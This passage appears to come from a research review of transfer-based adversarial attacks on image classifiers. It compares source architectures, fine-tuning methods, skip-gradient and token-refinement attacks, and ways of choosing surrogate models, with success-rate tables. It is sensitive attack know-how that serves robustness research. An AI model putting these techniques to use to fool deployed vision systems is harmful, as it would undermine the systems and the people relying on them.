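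### Full fine-tuning and adapters

The flower result suggested that retraining every layer gives good protection, but later work with vision transformers contradicts this. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attacked models fine-tuned in three ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA and AdaptFormer freeze the parent. LoRA learns small, low-rank corrections to the parent's attention layers, and AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules beside its fully connected layers.

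A vision transformer represents an image as a list of vectors called tokens. The attack changes the image to make the tokens at layer $k$ point in directions as different as possible from their original ones, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\ f^k(x')_t\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens and $f^k(x)_t$ is token $t$ at that layer. It first tries the first layer. If the average cosine stays too high, it looks for the four most vulnerable layers in the rest of the network and attacks them together.

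Zheng and colleagues used three parent models, each pretrained on ImageNet by a different method, and ten new datasets. The next table gives average success rates for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10/255. NRDM is an older attack that distorts one chosen layer. PAP, which Ban and Dong proposed in 2022, computes a single perturbation for all images.

| Attack on the parent | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
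|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50.72% | 63.22% | 66.50% |
| NRDM | 82.49% | 85.81% | 92.53% |
| Zheng and colleagues' attack | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

The success rates include images that the target would have misclassified anyway, so lower clean accuracy could explain part of the adapters' apparent weakness. This is less likely given a further test with a parent adversarially trained at 8/255. LoRA and full fine-tuning then gave similar clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded almost 10 percentage points more often against LoRA. The attack also succeeded much less often overall, below 30% for full fine-tuning and below 45% for LoRA, so targets can inherit some of a parent's robustness as well as its weaknesses.

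The gap between 93.11% and the 37.25% for flowers probably has several causes, including different architectures, budgets and attack aims. Wang, Yao and colleagues' untargeted attack was still designed to imitate another image, whereas Zheng and colleagues' attack only had to move the representation away from the original, which is easier.

The most vulnerable layers differed between parent models. They were layers 1 to 3 in a parent trained to fill in hidden patches, 7 to 9 in one trained by contrastive learning, and 11 and 12 in one trained with labels. PAP, which attacks early layers, had a success rate of 94.74% when the first parent was fully fine-tuned but only 23.02% when the second was. An attacker who always targets early layers could therefore badly underestimate how much vulnerability a fine-tuned model has inherited.

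*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a public encoder to make adversarial examples meant to push any model built on that encoder towards a predictable class, even after fine-tuning. This is a harder goal than that of earlier attacks of this kind, which were untargeted.

### A shared parent and an independent source compared

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared sources that were related and unrelated to the target. A related source shared a parent model with the target, and that parent had been trained on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers. The target classified handwritten digits from USPS, a dataset of scanned mail, and the source classified MNIST digits. All the models had the same small convolutional architecture.

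The adversarial examples were USPS test images altered by one fast-gradient-sign step of 0.125 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or about 16 brightness levels. The attack used only images that the target had classified correctly, so the target's accuracy before the attack was 100%.

| Relation between source and target | Target's accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained independently from random weights | above 80% | below 20% |
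| Both fine-tuned from the SVHN model | 70.59% | 29.41% |
| Target fine-tuned from the source | 17.53% | 82.47% |

When the source and target shared a parent model, the success rate rose by at least 9 percentage points, and using the target's own parent as the source raised it by more than 62. Adversarial examples computed on the parent even fooled the target more often than those from a one-step attack computed on the target itself.

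However, the target's starting weights changed from row to row, so it was not the same network in each. It was also fine-tuned on only 74 USPS images, which is little data to move it away from its parent. But general fragility in fine-tuned models is unlikely to explain the result. In another test at the same budget, an MNIST model fine-tuned from an SVHN model kept 84.96% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 50.86% for one trained from random weights.

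Sharing a parent model didn't always improve transfer. When the parent had been trained on MNIST and the source and target classified coloured digit images, adversarial examples transferred less well, relative to a direct attack, than they did between independent models. Zhang, Song and colleagues suggest that MNIST was too different from the source and target tasks.

### Weights, architecture and data arrive together

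A fine-tuned target normally has its parent's architecture and inherits its weights, which carry what the parent learned from its training data. A high success rate from the parent could therefore come from the shared architecture, weights or data. Zhang, Song and colleagues held the architecture fixed, so it can't explain the differences they found, but a target that starts from the MNIST source's weights also carries what that source learned from 60,000 MNIST images.

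Isolating the effect of shared weights would require attacking one fine-tuned target from two sources with the same architecture and pretraining data. One source would be the pretrained model that the target was fine-tuned from, and the other would be trained in the same way from different random weights. Any consistent difference in how well their attacks transfer, over several such pairs, would come from the inherited weights. The experiments on frozen layers come closest to this, because attacks worked best at the deepest layer that the target had kept unchanged.

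Some attacks also succeed without inherited weights. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), perturbations made with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 transferred to traffic-sign classifiers built on encoders trained on ImageNet. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that models built on open foundation models, including multimodal ones, inherit their weaknesses, but attacks made on the matching encoder were not always the strongest. Attacks made on ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, harmed two image-segmentation models built on ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, more than attacks made on their own type of encoder did.

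## Comparisons of architectures: convolutional networks, transformers and MLPs

An attacker who does not know which pretrained model a target came from still has to choose an architecture for the source model. Researchers have compared architectures mostly by downloading trained models and testing how well attacks transfer between pairs of them. Attacks usually transfer best between models of the same family, but the reason is less clear, because downloaded models also differ in training data, augmentation and input size.

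Three families account for most of the results.

- A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. VGG networks are plain stacks of such layers. ResNets add skip connections, which carry a block's input around its layers and add it to their output. DenseNets connect each layer to all later layers in the same block.
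- A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token. Its attention layers update every token with information from the others, using weights computed from the image itself. An extra "class token" collects information from the patches, and the final classifier reads only that token.
- An MLP-Mixer uses the same kind of patches but no attention. Fully connected layers, known as multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, mix information across patches and within each patch.

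### VGG networks as sources

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models from seven convolutional families. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were clearly the best sources under every attack algorithm, both targeted and untargeted. Most other sources fooled mainly models from their own family. With an iterative attack, transfer between models of different depths was close to 100% within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. Examples made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but examples made on Inception-v2 were much less effective against VGG.

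The near-perfect rates were measured at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost five times the 16/255 common in later work. The VGGs also had the highest rates at 0.1 and 0.2, so their advantage does not depend on the largest budget. Some models took larger images than others, so Su and colleagues cropped or padded the adversarial examples to fit, which may have weakened transfer between some pairs of models.

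The VGG advantage has lasted. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image through a generative model's internal representation of it instead of editing pixels directly. With VGG-16 as the source, the attack had an average success rate of 98.4% against a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers. The paper suggests that VGG transfers well because it learns simpler, more generic features. Su and colleagues had offered a similar reason, that later networks all build on VGG's plain convolutional design.

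VGGs may also transfer well because their original design doesn't use batch normalisation. In the experiments described earlier, removing it steadied a network's input gradient and improved transfer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used VGGs with batch normalisation and still found success rates above 90% between two of them, nearly twice the rate from any other architecture. But that result concerns transfer within the VGG family. Attacking the same ResNets and transformers from VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation would better test why VGGs transfer well to other architectures.

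### Transfer between families

Several studies in 2021 added transformers to the comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran a seven-step untargeted attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Their success rates include the errors each target makes without an attack, which are shown in the first row of the table.

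| Source | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.7% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.7% | 50.5% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 25.3% | 89.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.7% | 35.6% | 81.6% |

Every source's adversarial examples transferred far better to the larger model of its own family than to the other two targets. Between families, the ResNet's examples raised the large transformer's error rate by only 4 points, while the source transformer's raised ResNet-50's by about 25. Transformers were also better sources than convolutional networks against MLPs, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* later reported the same for MLP-Mixer and a related model, ResMLP.

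In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured transfer between pairs of models, using only images that both models had classified correctly. They ran three attacks on each pair at nearly the same budget and reported the highest transfer rate. Besides transformers and ordinary ResNets, they tested Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets pretrained on a larger dataset in much the same way as the transformers. The next table shows some of their ImageNet results.

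| Source | ViT-L/16 | BiT-152 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| BiT-50 | 8.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Adversarial examples usually transfer better between models of the same family. This held for the transformers and the ordinary ResNets but not for the BiT models. BiT-50's examples fooled the larger BiT model about as rarely as those from the other two sources did.

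A difference in input size can also remove the advantage of transferring within a family. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled the 224-pixel version of ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time but the 512-pixel version only 39.6% of the time, slightly less often than they fooled ResNet-152. Some of the gap between families may therefore come from differences in the models' input formats.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same asymmetry with a one-step attack. At large budgets, some transformer sources did better against convolutional targets than convolutional sources did. The iterative attacks above gave the opposite result, so the best source family may depend on the attack as well as the target.

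### Swin, ConvNeXt, hybrids and state-space models

Newer designs mix features from different families. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows between layers and produces coarser feature maps in deeper layers, much as a convolutional network does. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design choices taken from transformers, such as larger filters and a first layer that cuts the image into patches. Hybrids combine convolution and attention in one network.

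A state-space model reads a sequence of patches one at a time and keeps a running summary $h_t$:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch, $y_t$ is the output, and the matrices determine what the model keeps, adds and reads out. VMamba, an image model of this kind, computes some of these quantities from the input and scans the image horizontally and vertically.

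*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) tested transfer between VMamba and three kinds of transformer. It used PGD, with a budget of only 1/255 in the direct attacks. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but a different training recipe. The figures below are for the small version of each model.

| Source | Target | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
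|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | Swin | 83.2% | 69.7% | 13.5 |
| VMamba | DeiT | 79.8% | 76.1% | 3.7 |
| VMamba | ViT | 74.7% | 71.8% | 2.9 |
| Swin | VMamba | 83.5% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| DeiT | VMamba | 83.5% | 79.6% | 3.9 |
| ViT | VMamba | 83.5% | 80.8% | 2.7 |

Adversarial examples transferred much better between VMamba and Swin than between either of them and the plain transformers. Du and colleagues attribute this to the coarse-to-fine hierarchy that the two share. A network's overall layout may therefore matter more than whether it uses attention. The results were less consistent for the largest models, where one version of VMamba-B lowered Swin-B's accuracy by 14.7 points and another by only 3.5, so two models of the same design and size can differ greatly as sources.

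In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial examples from a hybrid source, a ResNet that fed its features to a transformer, transferred better than those from ViT-B/16. They fooled BiT-50 61.0% of the time and a small ResNet-56 26.7% of the time, compared with 43.4% and 13.9% for ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the hybrid kept its advantage against BiT-50, but its lead against ResNet-56 shrank to two percentage points (11.0% versus 9.0%).

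Hybrid models, which combine convolution with attention, differ so much as targets that the label is of little use. *NAT* (2025) compares five attacks that train a network to generate perturbations. In its basic setting, the paper's own attack fooled the hybrid MobileViT 92.1% of the time and the hybrid MaxViT only 22.9%, compared with 70.9% for ConvNeXt. For each of the five attacks, MobileViT was the easiest of the 18 targets to fool and MaxViT was one of the two hardest.

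A stronger attack narrows the gap between families without closing it. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) attacks four transformers at once, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its examples still fooled convolutional networks 88.3% of the time on average, though much less often than they fooled other transformers.

### Skip connections

Explanations for these differences often involve a particular component of the network. A component can change what the source model learns, in which case adversarial examples made with plain PGD should transfer better or worse. It can also give the attacker something to exploit when computing gradients, in which case the effect on transfer is a property of the attack. Skip connections are the best-known example, and most of the evidence that they matter comes from attacks that exploit them in this way.

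A skip connection gives the gradient two ways back through each block, either along the connection or through the block's own layers. If $z_i$ is the output of block $i$ and $f_{i+1}$ stands for the layers of the next block, the gradient in a network with $L$ blocks is

$$\nabla_x \ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(I+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

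with $\gamma=1$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that gradients taken along the skip connections transferred better. When they bypassed the layers of the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 on the way back, success against VGG-19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%.

Their skip gradient method makes this adjustment throughout the network by setting $\gamma$ below 1. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each route back through the network, and the term for a route through the layers of $k$ blocks is scaled by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.5$, a route through the layers of three blocks is scaled to an eighth, while a route that uses only skip connections is unchanged. The network's weights and predictions stay the same, but the attacker no longer follows the true gradient of the network's loss.

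The table gives success rates against Inception v3, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 16/255.

| Source | Plain PGD | Skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples transfer better from source models with more skip connections. Their results with plain PGD support this only weakly. ResNet-50 has twice as many blocks as ResNet-18 but did no better, and DenseNets differ from ResNets in more than the number of connections. All eight sources they tested had skip connections, so the experiment has no comparison network without them. VGG networks, which have no skip connections, were the best sources in the tests by Su and colleagues. Skip connections therefore seem to help mainly by giving the attacker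 a useful way to alter the gradient.

### Patches and attention

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, argue that transformers transfer poorly because ordinary attacks use them badly. Such attacks depend only on the final class token, although every block of the transformer produces its own version of that token. Their "self-ensemble" sends each version through the final classifier $g$, which turns a transformer with $n$ blocks into $n$ classifiers:

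$$F_k(x)=g\big(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,n$$

The attack then tries to raise the loss of all the classifiers together, without changing the source model's weights. In the DeiT models tested, however, the classifiers from the first six blocks had almost zero accuracy, because training had never matched the early class tokens to the final classifier.

Naseer and colleagues therefore added "token refinement", which trains a small module after each block to make its tokens more useful for classification. The attacker then computes gradients through these new layers, so refinement changes the source model as well as the attack. Together the two techniques considerably improved transfer to both convolutional networks and transformers. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) objects that many transformers have too few class tokens for the method and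 that refinement requires slow training on ImageNet. For models without a class token, Naseer and colleagues suggest using the average of the patch tokens.

Later attacks also transfer better from the same transformer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) modifies the source model's forward pass during the attack. With ViT-B as the source, this raised average success against five defences to 70.8%, 24.3 percentage points more than a plain momentum attack. A plain attack therefore doesn't use everything the transformer has learned. But convolutional sources also improve with better attacks, so these gains don't prove that the two families would be equally good sources if attackers used both well.

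The patch size of a source transformer has an inconsistent effect on transfer. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests by Mahmood and colleagues, a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches was a better source than one with 16-pixel patches against every convolutional target. On CIFAR-10, 60.8% of its examples fooled BiT-50, compared with 43.4% for the 16-pixel version. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference, with success rates of 35.7% and 37.6% against DenseNet-121.

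Adversarial examples transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction, but attention does not seem to be the reason. Examples made on Mixer-B/16, which has patches but no attention, fooled ResNet-50 as often as those made on ViT-B/16. Benz and colleagues point instead to the way convolutional networks respond to a pattern wherever it appears. They trained small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. The perturbations made on the convolutional network were stripes repeated across the whole image, those made on a fully connected network were a single stripe in the middle, and those made on a transformer were square patches. This makes it plausible that architecture shapes perturbations in ways that other families of networks do not respond to, though the task had only two images, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

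### Fine detail and blocked gradients

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* attributes the asymmetry to sensitivity to fine detail. It splits each perturbation into a high-frequency part, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, and a low-frequency part, which varies gradually. The next table shows each model's accuracy when a direct attack with a budget of 0.01 kept only one of the two parts.

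| Model | Low-frequency part only | High-frequency part only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% |

The paper argues that fine patterns tend to be specific to one model. If so, an attack on a transformer would transfer better because it relies on them less. The Mixer doesn't fit this explanation. It was almost as sensitive to fine detail as the ResNet, yet it matched the transformer as a source against ResNet-50 in the transfer tests. Attention also doesn't guarantee low sensitivity to fine detail. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), Swin-T kept more than 90% accuracy under low-frequency attacks but fell below 1% under the strongest high-frequency attack. ConvNeXt and VMamba behaved similarly. All these figures come from direct attacks, so they measure each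 model's sensitivity rather than transfer. Transferring the low- and high-frequency parts of a perturbation separately would test the explanation more directly.

Activation functions and pooling can also remove gradient information that an attacker could use. The activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the gradient through it is then zero as well. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. If these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient reaches only the first, even though the second is nearly as large and another network might rely on it. Zhang and colleagues explain that two attacks, LinBP and BPA, restore some of the gradient that such layers cut off. Because these attacks leave the trained source unchanged, as the skip gradient method does, they do not show that a source trained with a smoother activation function would transfer better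 under plain PGD. ConvNeXt uses a smoother function, but it also differs from older networks in its normalisation, filter size and first layer, so comparing it with them would not isolate the effect of the activation function.

### Architecture or training recipe?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the usual training recipe makes adversarial examples from transformers transfer less well. As evidence, they compare downloaded ViTs trained in the usual way with ViTs trained using SAM. The table gives untargeted success rates against DenseNet-121 at a budget of 16/255. The attack in the last column also uses momentum and random changes to the input at each step.

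| Source | Clean accuracy | Plain PGD | PGD with momentum and input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, usual recipe | 84.5% | 37.6% | 75.3% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2% | 69.9% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/32, usual recipe | 80.7% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7% | 55.8% | 78.1% |

Under plain PGD, the SAM versions did better against all six targets, by 11 to 32 points, despite their lower accuracy. Architecture can't explain the difference, because it is the same within each pair. The difference can't be attributed to SAM alone either, because the usual models were pretrained at large scale and then fine-tuned with mixup and another strong augmentation, while the SAM models were trained from scratch on ImageNet. Earlier results on small images suggest that using SAM and dropping mixup would each help, but the effect of dropping the pretraining is unknown. With an improved attack, the usual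 ViT-B/16 did slightly better than the SAM version did under plain PGD, so Naseer and colleagues could be right about the attack as well.

Training recipes matter just as much for convolutional sources. Benz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and one pretrained on about 940 million images with hashtags. Adversarial examples from the ordinary model fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 in 80.6% of cases, compared with 49.4% for those from the pretrained model. Sharing the target's recipe also helped more than sharing its depth. When the target was an ordinary ResNet-50, examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those from the pretrained ResNet-50.

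Changing the recipe did not make these ResNets useful against transformers, however. Adversarial examples from each ResNet-50 gave ViT-L/16 an error rate of about 13.5%, less than 3 percentage points above its rate without an attack. BiT-50 was a worse source against transformers than the ordinary ResNet-50, although it should have been better if different pretraining were the main obstacle to transfer between the families. BiT also uses a different kind of normalisation, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

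Training can greatly affect how easily transferred examples fool target transformers of the same basic design. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested visible patches designed to fool convolutional object detectors. The patches fooled a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels 40.04% of the time and one pretrained without labels, using DINO, 99.97% of the time. These patches are not small perturbations, but the gap is a reason not to treat one downloaded transformer as typical.

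Architecture and training recipe therefore both matter, but comparisons of downloaded models can't yet show how much of the gap is due to each. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources kept their advantage in all four pairings of convolutional networks and transformers, while the baseline rate varied with the pairing. A direct test would be to train a ResNet and a ViT with each of two recipes, keep the images and input size the same, and attack the same targets from all four sources. The targets would need to include both architectures trained with both recipes, since a source may do well only because its recipe matches the target's.

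## Accuracy, size and measured robustness as predictors

Sites that host pretrained models usually list each model's accuracy and number of parameters. The public leaderboard RobustBench also lists accuracy under attack for defended models. If these figures predicted transfer, an attacker could choose a source model from these listings without training any models or querying the target.

### Accuracy on clean images

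Zhang and colleagues measured how well four properties of a source model predicted its transfer rate across the training methods they studied. They calculated 24 correlations for each property, one for each of four targets at each of three attack budgets on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

| Property of the source | Lowest correlation with transfer | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | −0.26 | 0.29 |
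| How often the attack fooled the source itself | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Smoothness | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 | 0.92 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in transfer that a straight-line fit accounts for. Accuracy therefore accounted for at most 8% of the variation, while gradient similarity accounted for 34% to 85%.

The correlation between source accuracy and transfer was positive for all eight targets at a budget of 4/255 and negative for all eight at 16/255. Smoothness matters more at large budgets, and some methods that smooth a source also slightly reduce its accuracy. This could produce the negative correlation at 16/255 even if accuracy itself has no effect on transfer.

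Smoothness and gradient similarity together account for 69% to 92%, as mentioned earlier, which is less than the sum of their separate figures because the two properties overlap. With a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, smoothness alone accounts for 29%, similarity alone for 83%, and the two together for 91%. At 16/255, each alone accounts for about 57%, and the two together for 88%. Smoothness adds 8 points to what similarity explains at the small budget and about 30 points at the large one. Adding accuracy and the attack's success on the source raised the joint figure by at most 5 points.

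The correlations may understate the effect of accuracy, because the sources were all fairly accurate. The gradient-regularised CIFAR-10 models, for example, ranged from 90.12% to 95.38%. Suppose each extra point of accuracy raises the transfer rate by one point, and other differences between sources add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is then 0.07 if the sources' accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 0.60 if the standard deviation is 15 points, even though the effect of accuracy is the same.

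Accuracy did matter in a comparison of more varied models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* plotted ImageNet source models by test error and number of parameters, with a VGG-19 as the target. Sources with a high test error fooled the target much less often. The paper argues that an inaccurate model must have decision boundaries unlike those of an accurate one. An attacker can therefore use accuracy to rule out poor classifiers but not to choose among good ones. Ruling out less accurate models can still exclude good sources. For example, the ViT-B/32 trained with SAM was a better source than the ordinary version, despite being 7 points less accurate.

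### Why gradient similarity needs a target

Gradient similarity is a property of a pair of models, so a page describing a single model could not list it. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of standard ResNet-18s with those of VGG-16s trained in several ways. The mean cosine was 0.141 for standard VGG-16s, 0.056 for those trained with CutMix and 0.014 for those trained with label smoothing. The ranking of sources can also change with the target. Against a standard target, a source trained with CutMix had a much lower cosine than the standard source, but against a CutMix target its cosine was slightly higher (0.064).

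Cosines also predict poorly which target is easier to fool. The standard source fooled the target trained with label smoothing 72.3% of the time, even though the cosine was 0.014. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each target, so their high correlations concern which source works best against a given target.

### Size and depth

The best sources in the 2018 plot combined a low test error with few parameters. Adversarial examples from deeper models appeared to transfer less well, and the paper advised attackers not to use such models, though it could not fully explain the result. Mądry and colleagues had also reported that transfer falls as networks grow. Attacks between two wide adversarially trained networks succeeded less often than attacks between two narrower ones. But the target in that comparison was also larger, and larger targets may be harder to fool.

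The case for small sources is that a network with little capacity has less room for patterns of its own. Suppose each model's gradient has a part of length $a$ along patterns that all models share and a private part of length $b$, perpendicular to every other model's. The cosine between source $F$ and target $G$ is then

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{a_F\,a_G}{\sqrt{(a_F^2+b_F^2)(a_G^2+b_G^2)}}$$

If a target has $a_G=1$ and $b_G=2$, a large source with $a_F=1$ and $b_F=3$ has a cosine of 0.14 with it, and a smaller source with $a_F=1$ and $b_F=1$ has a cosine of 0.32. But if the smaller source is too weak to learn most of the shared patterns and its $a_F$ is only 0.3, the cosine drops to 0.13. This would explain why adversarial examples in the 2018 plot transferred better from models that were both small and accurate.

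Smaller models aren't always better sources. In the plain PGD tests by Wu and colleagues, DenseNet-201 was a better source than the smaller DenseNet-121, and ResNet-152 did slightly better than ResNet-18. VGG-16 has repeatedly been among the best sources, though it has about 138 million parameters, more than five times as many as ResNet-50. The 2018 plot left out VGG-style sources because the target was a VGG. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) attacked models that rank images by similarity and found that a ResNet-18 was the best source, while the much smaller LeNet was middling.

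Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, compared 48 ImageNet models as both sources and targets, and found small models at both ends of the source ranking. Against every target, DPN-68b, the shallowest of three models from one convolutional family, was a bad source, while a distilled version of PiT-small, a small vision transformer, was a good one.

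Demontis and colleagues found that adversarial examples from less complex source models transfer better, but they varied regularisation and kept the networks' size fixed, so their finding doesn't settle whether size predicts transfer. A large, smooth network may be less complex in their sense than a small, rough one, so parameter count is a poor substitute for their measure.

### Measured robustness

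*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tests whether a leaderboard score can identify a good source model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of direct attacks, then used one random model from each tenth of the ranking to attack all the other defended models. Across nine attacks, the correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

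With ten sources, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The nine correlations all use the same ten sources, so one unusual model could affect every one of them.

The following invented figures show how completely a correlation can miss the rise and fall seen under adversarial training.

| Source, from least to most robust | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
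|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate (%) | 20 | 28 | 34 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 20 |

Robustness completely determines the transfer rate here, but the correlation between them is exactly zero. The correlation would be 0.71 without the two most robust sources and −0.71 without the two least robust, so it depends on the range of robustness the sample covers.

Fenaux and colleagues also compared the least robust, median and most robust defended models as sources. The next table shows the average error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets, which was 12.28% without an attack.

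| Attack | Least robust source | Median source | Most robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 22.61% | 29.47% | 27.84% |
| PGN | 22.89% | 28.30% | 25.83% |
| Admix | 24.00% | 27.84% | 27.79% |
| LGV | 21.56% | 18.65% | 16.08% |
| Average of nine attacks | 19.43% | 21.28% | 20.55% |

The first three attacks did best, or equal best, with the median source, while LGV did better the less robust its source was. LGV gives the source more ordinary training before the attack, which may remove some of the robustness that the leaderboard measured. Three models are too few to establish that transfer peaks at intermediate robustness, because they may also differ in architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the averages for the median and most robust sources were almost equal, at 32.56% and 32.72%.

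### Models that differ only in their random seed

Two models can have the same architecture, training data and training recipe and still differ as sources. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two as sources and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they made 100 adversarial examples on each source. They paired the examples made with identical attack settings on the two sources and counted how often the two examples in a pair had the same outcome.

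The sources had the same outcome in 82% of cases for targeted transfer and 80% for untargeted transfer, and most of these matches were shared failures. When Katzir and Elovici left out examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 14% and 27%. It follows that about 79% of all targeted cases and 73% of all untargeted ones were shared failures.

The attack affects this result because it produced examples very close to the source's decision boundary, where a slight difference between two networks can change the outcome. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found a similar sensitivity with PGD at the very small budget of 1/255. Their examples fooled the ResNet-50 used to make them 98% of the time, but another ResNet-50 trained on the same images only about 20% of the time.

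Average transfer rates vary less than outcomes on individual images, because two sources can fail on different images and still succeed equally often. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, the error bar for standard sources over three seeds was at most 3.5 points. Other training methods were less consistent. A penalty on the weight gradient gave a targeted success rate of 40.4% against VGG-16 on ImageNette at 16/255, with an error bar of 20.8 points. An attacker who downloads one model trained this way could get a source much better or worse than average.

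### Methods that choose a source in advance

Maho and colleagues tested whether an attacker can do better than guess. They object to judging sources by success rate alone, because a robust source needs large perturbations, which will fool most weaker targets whatever their direction. They therefore measured how far an image must move in the direction the source provides before the target makes a mistake. Their score compares this distance, $d^{\mathrm{transfer}}$, with the distances needed by a direct attack that knows the target's weights and by an attack that makes 2,000 queries:

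$$T=\frac{\sum_j\left(d_j^{\mathrm{transfer}}-d_j^{\mathrm{query}}\right)}{\sum_j\left(d_j^{\mathrm{direct}}-d_j^{\mathrm{query}}\right)}$$

The sums run over the test images, with each attack's distances sorted by size. A score of 1 means that the transferred attack needs as much distortion as the direct attack, 0 means that it needs as much as the query attack, and a negative score means that it needs more than the query attack. If the average distances are 0.2 for the direct attack, 10.2 for the query attack and 5.2 for the transferred one, the score is 0.5.

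They tried three ways of choosing, excluding sources whose architecture resembled the target's.

- ModSim picks the source most similar to the target, judged by the labels that both give to 200 ordinary images.
- TransQ tries each source's perturbation on the attacker's other models and picks the source that fools them with the least distortion, so choosing takes no queries.
- FiT multiplies the two scores.

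The table gives results for an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step.

| Choice of source | One source | Three sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| TransQ | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| ModSim | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Random | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A random source did worse than the query attack on average. TransQ recovered about four fifths of the gap between a random choice and the best one, and FiT, which adds 200 queries, did only slightly better. Most of what an attacker can predict therefore seems to come from how well a perturbation works on models in general. Similarity might matter more if the candidates included the target's own architecture. Choosing by success rate instead of distortion scored −0.21, slightly worse than choosing at random.

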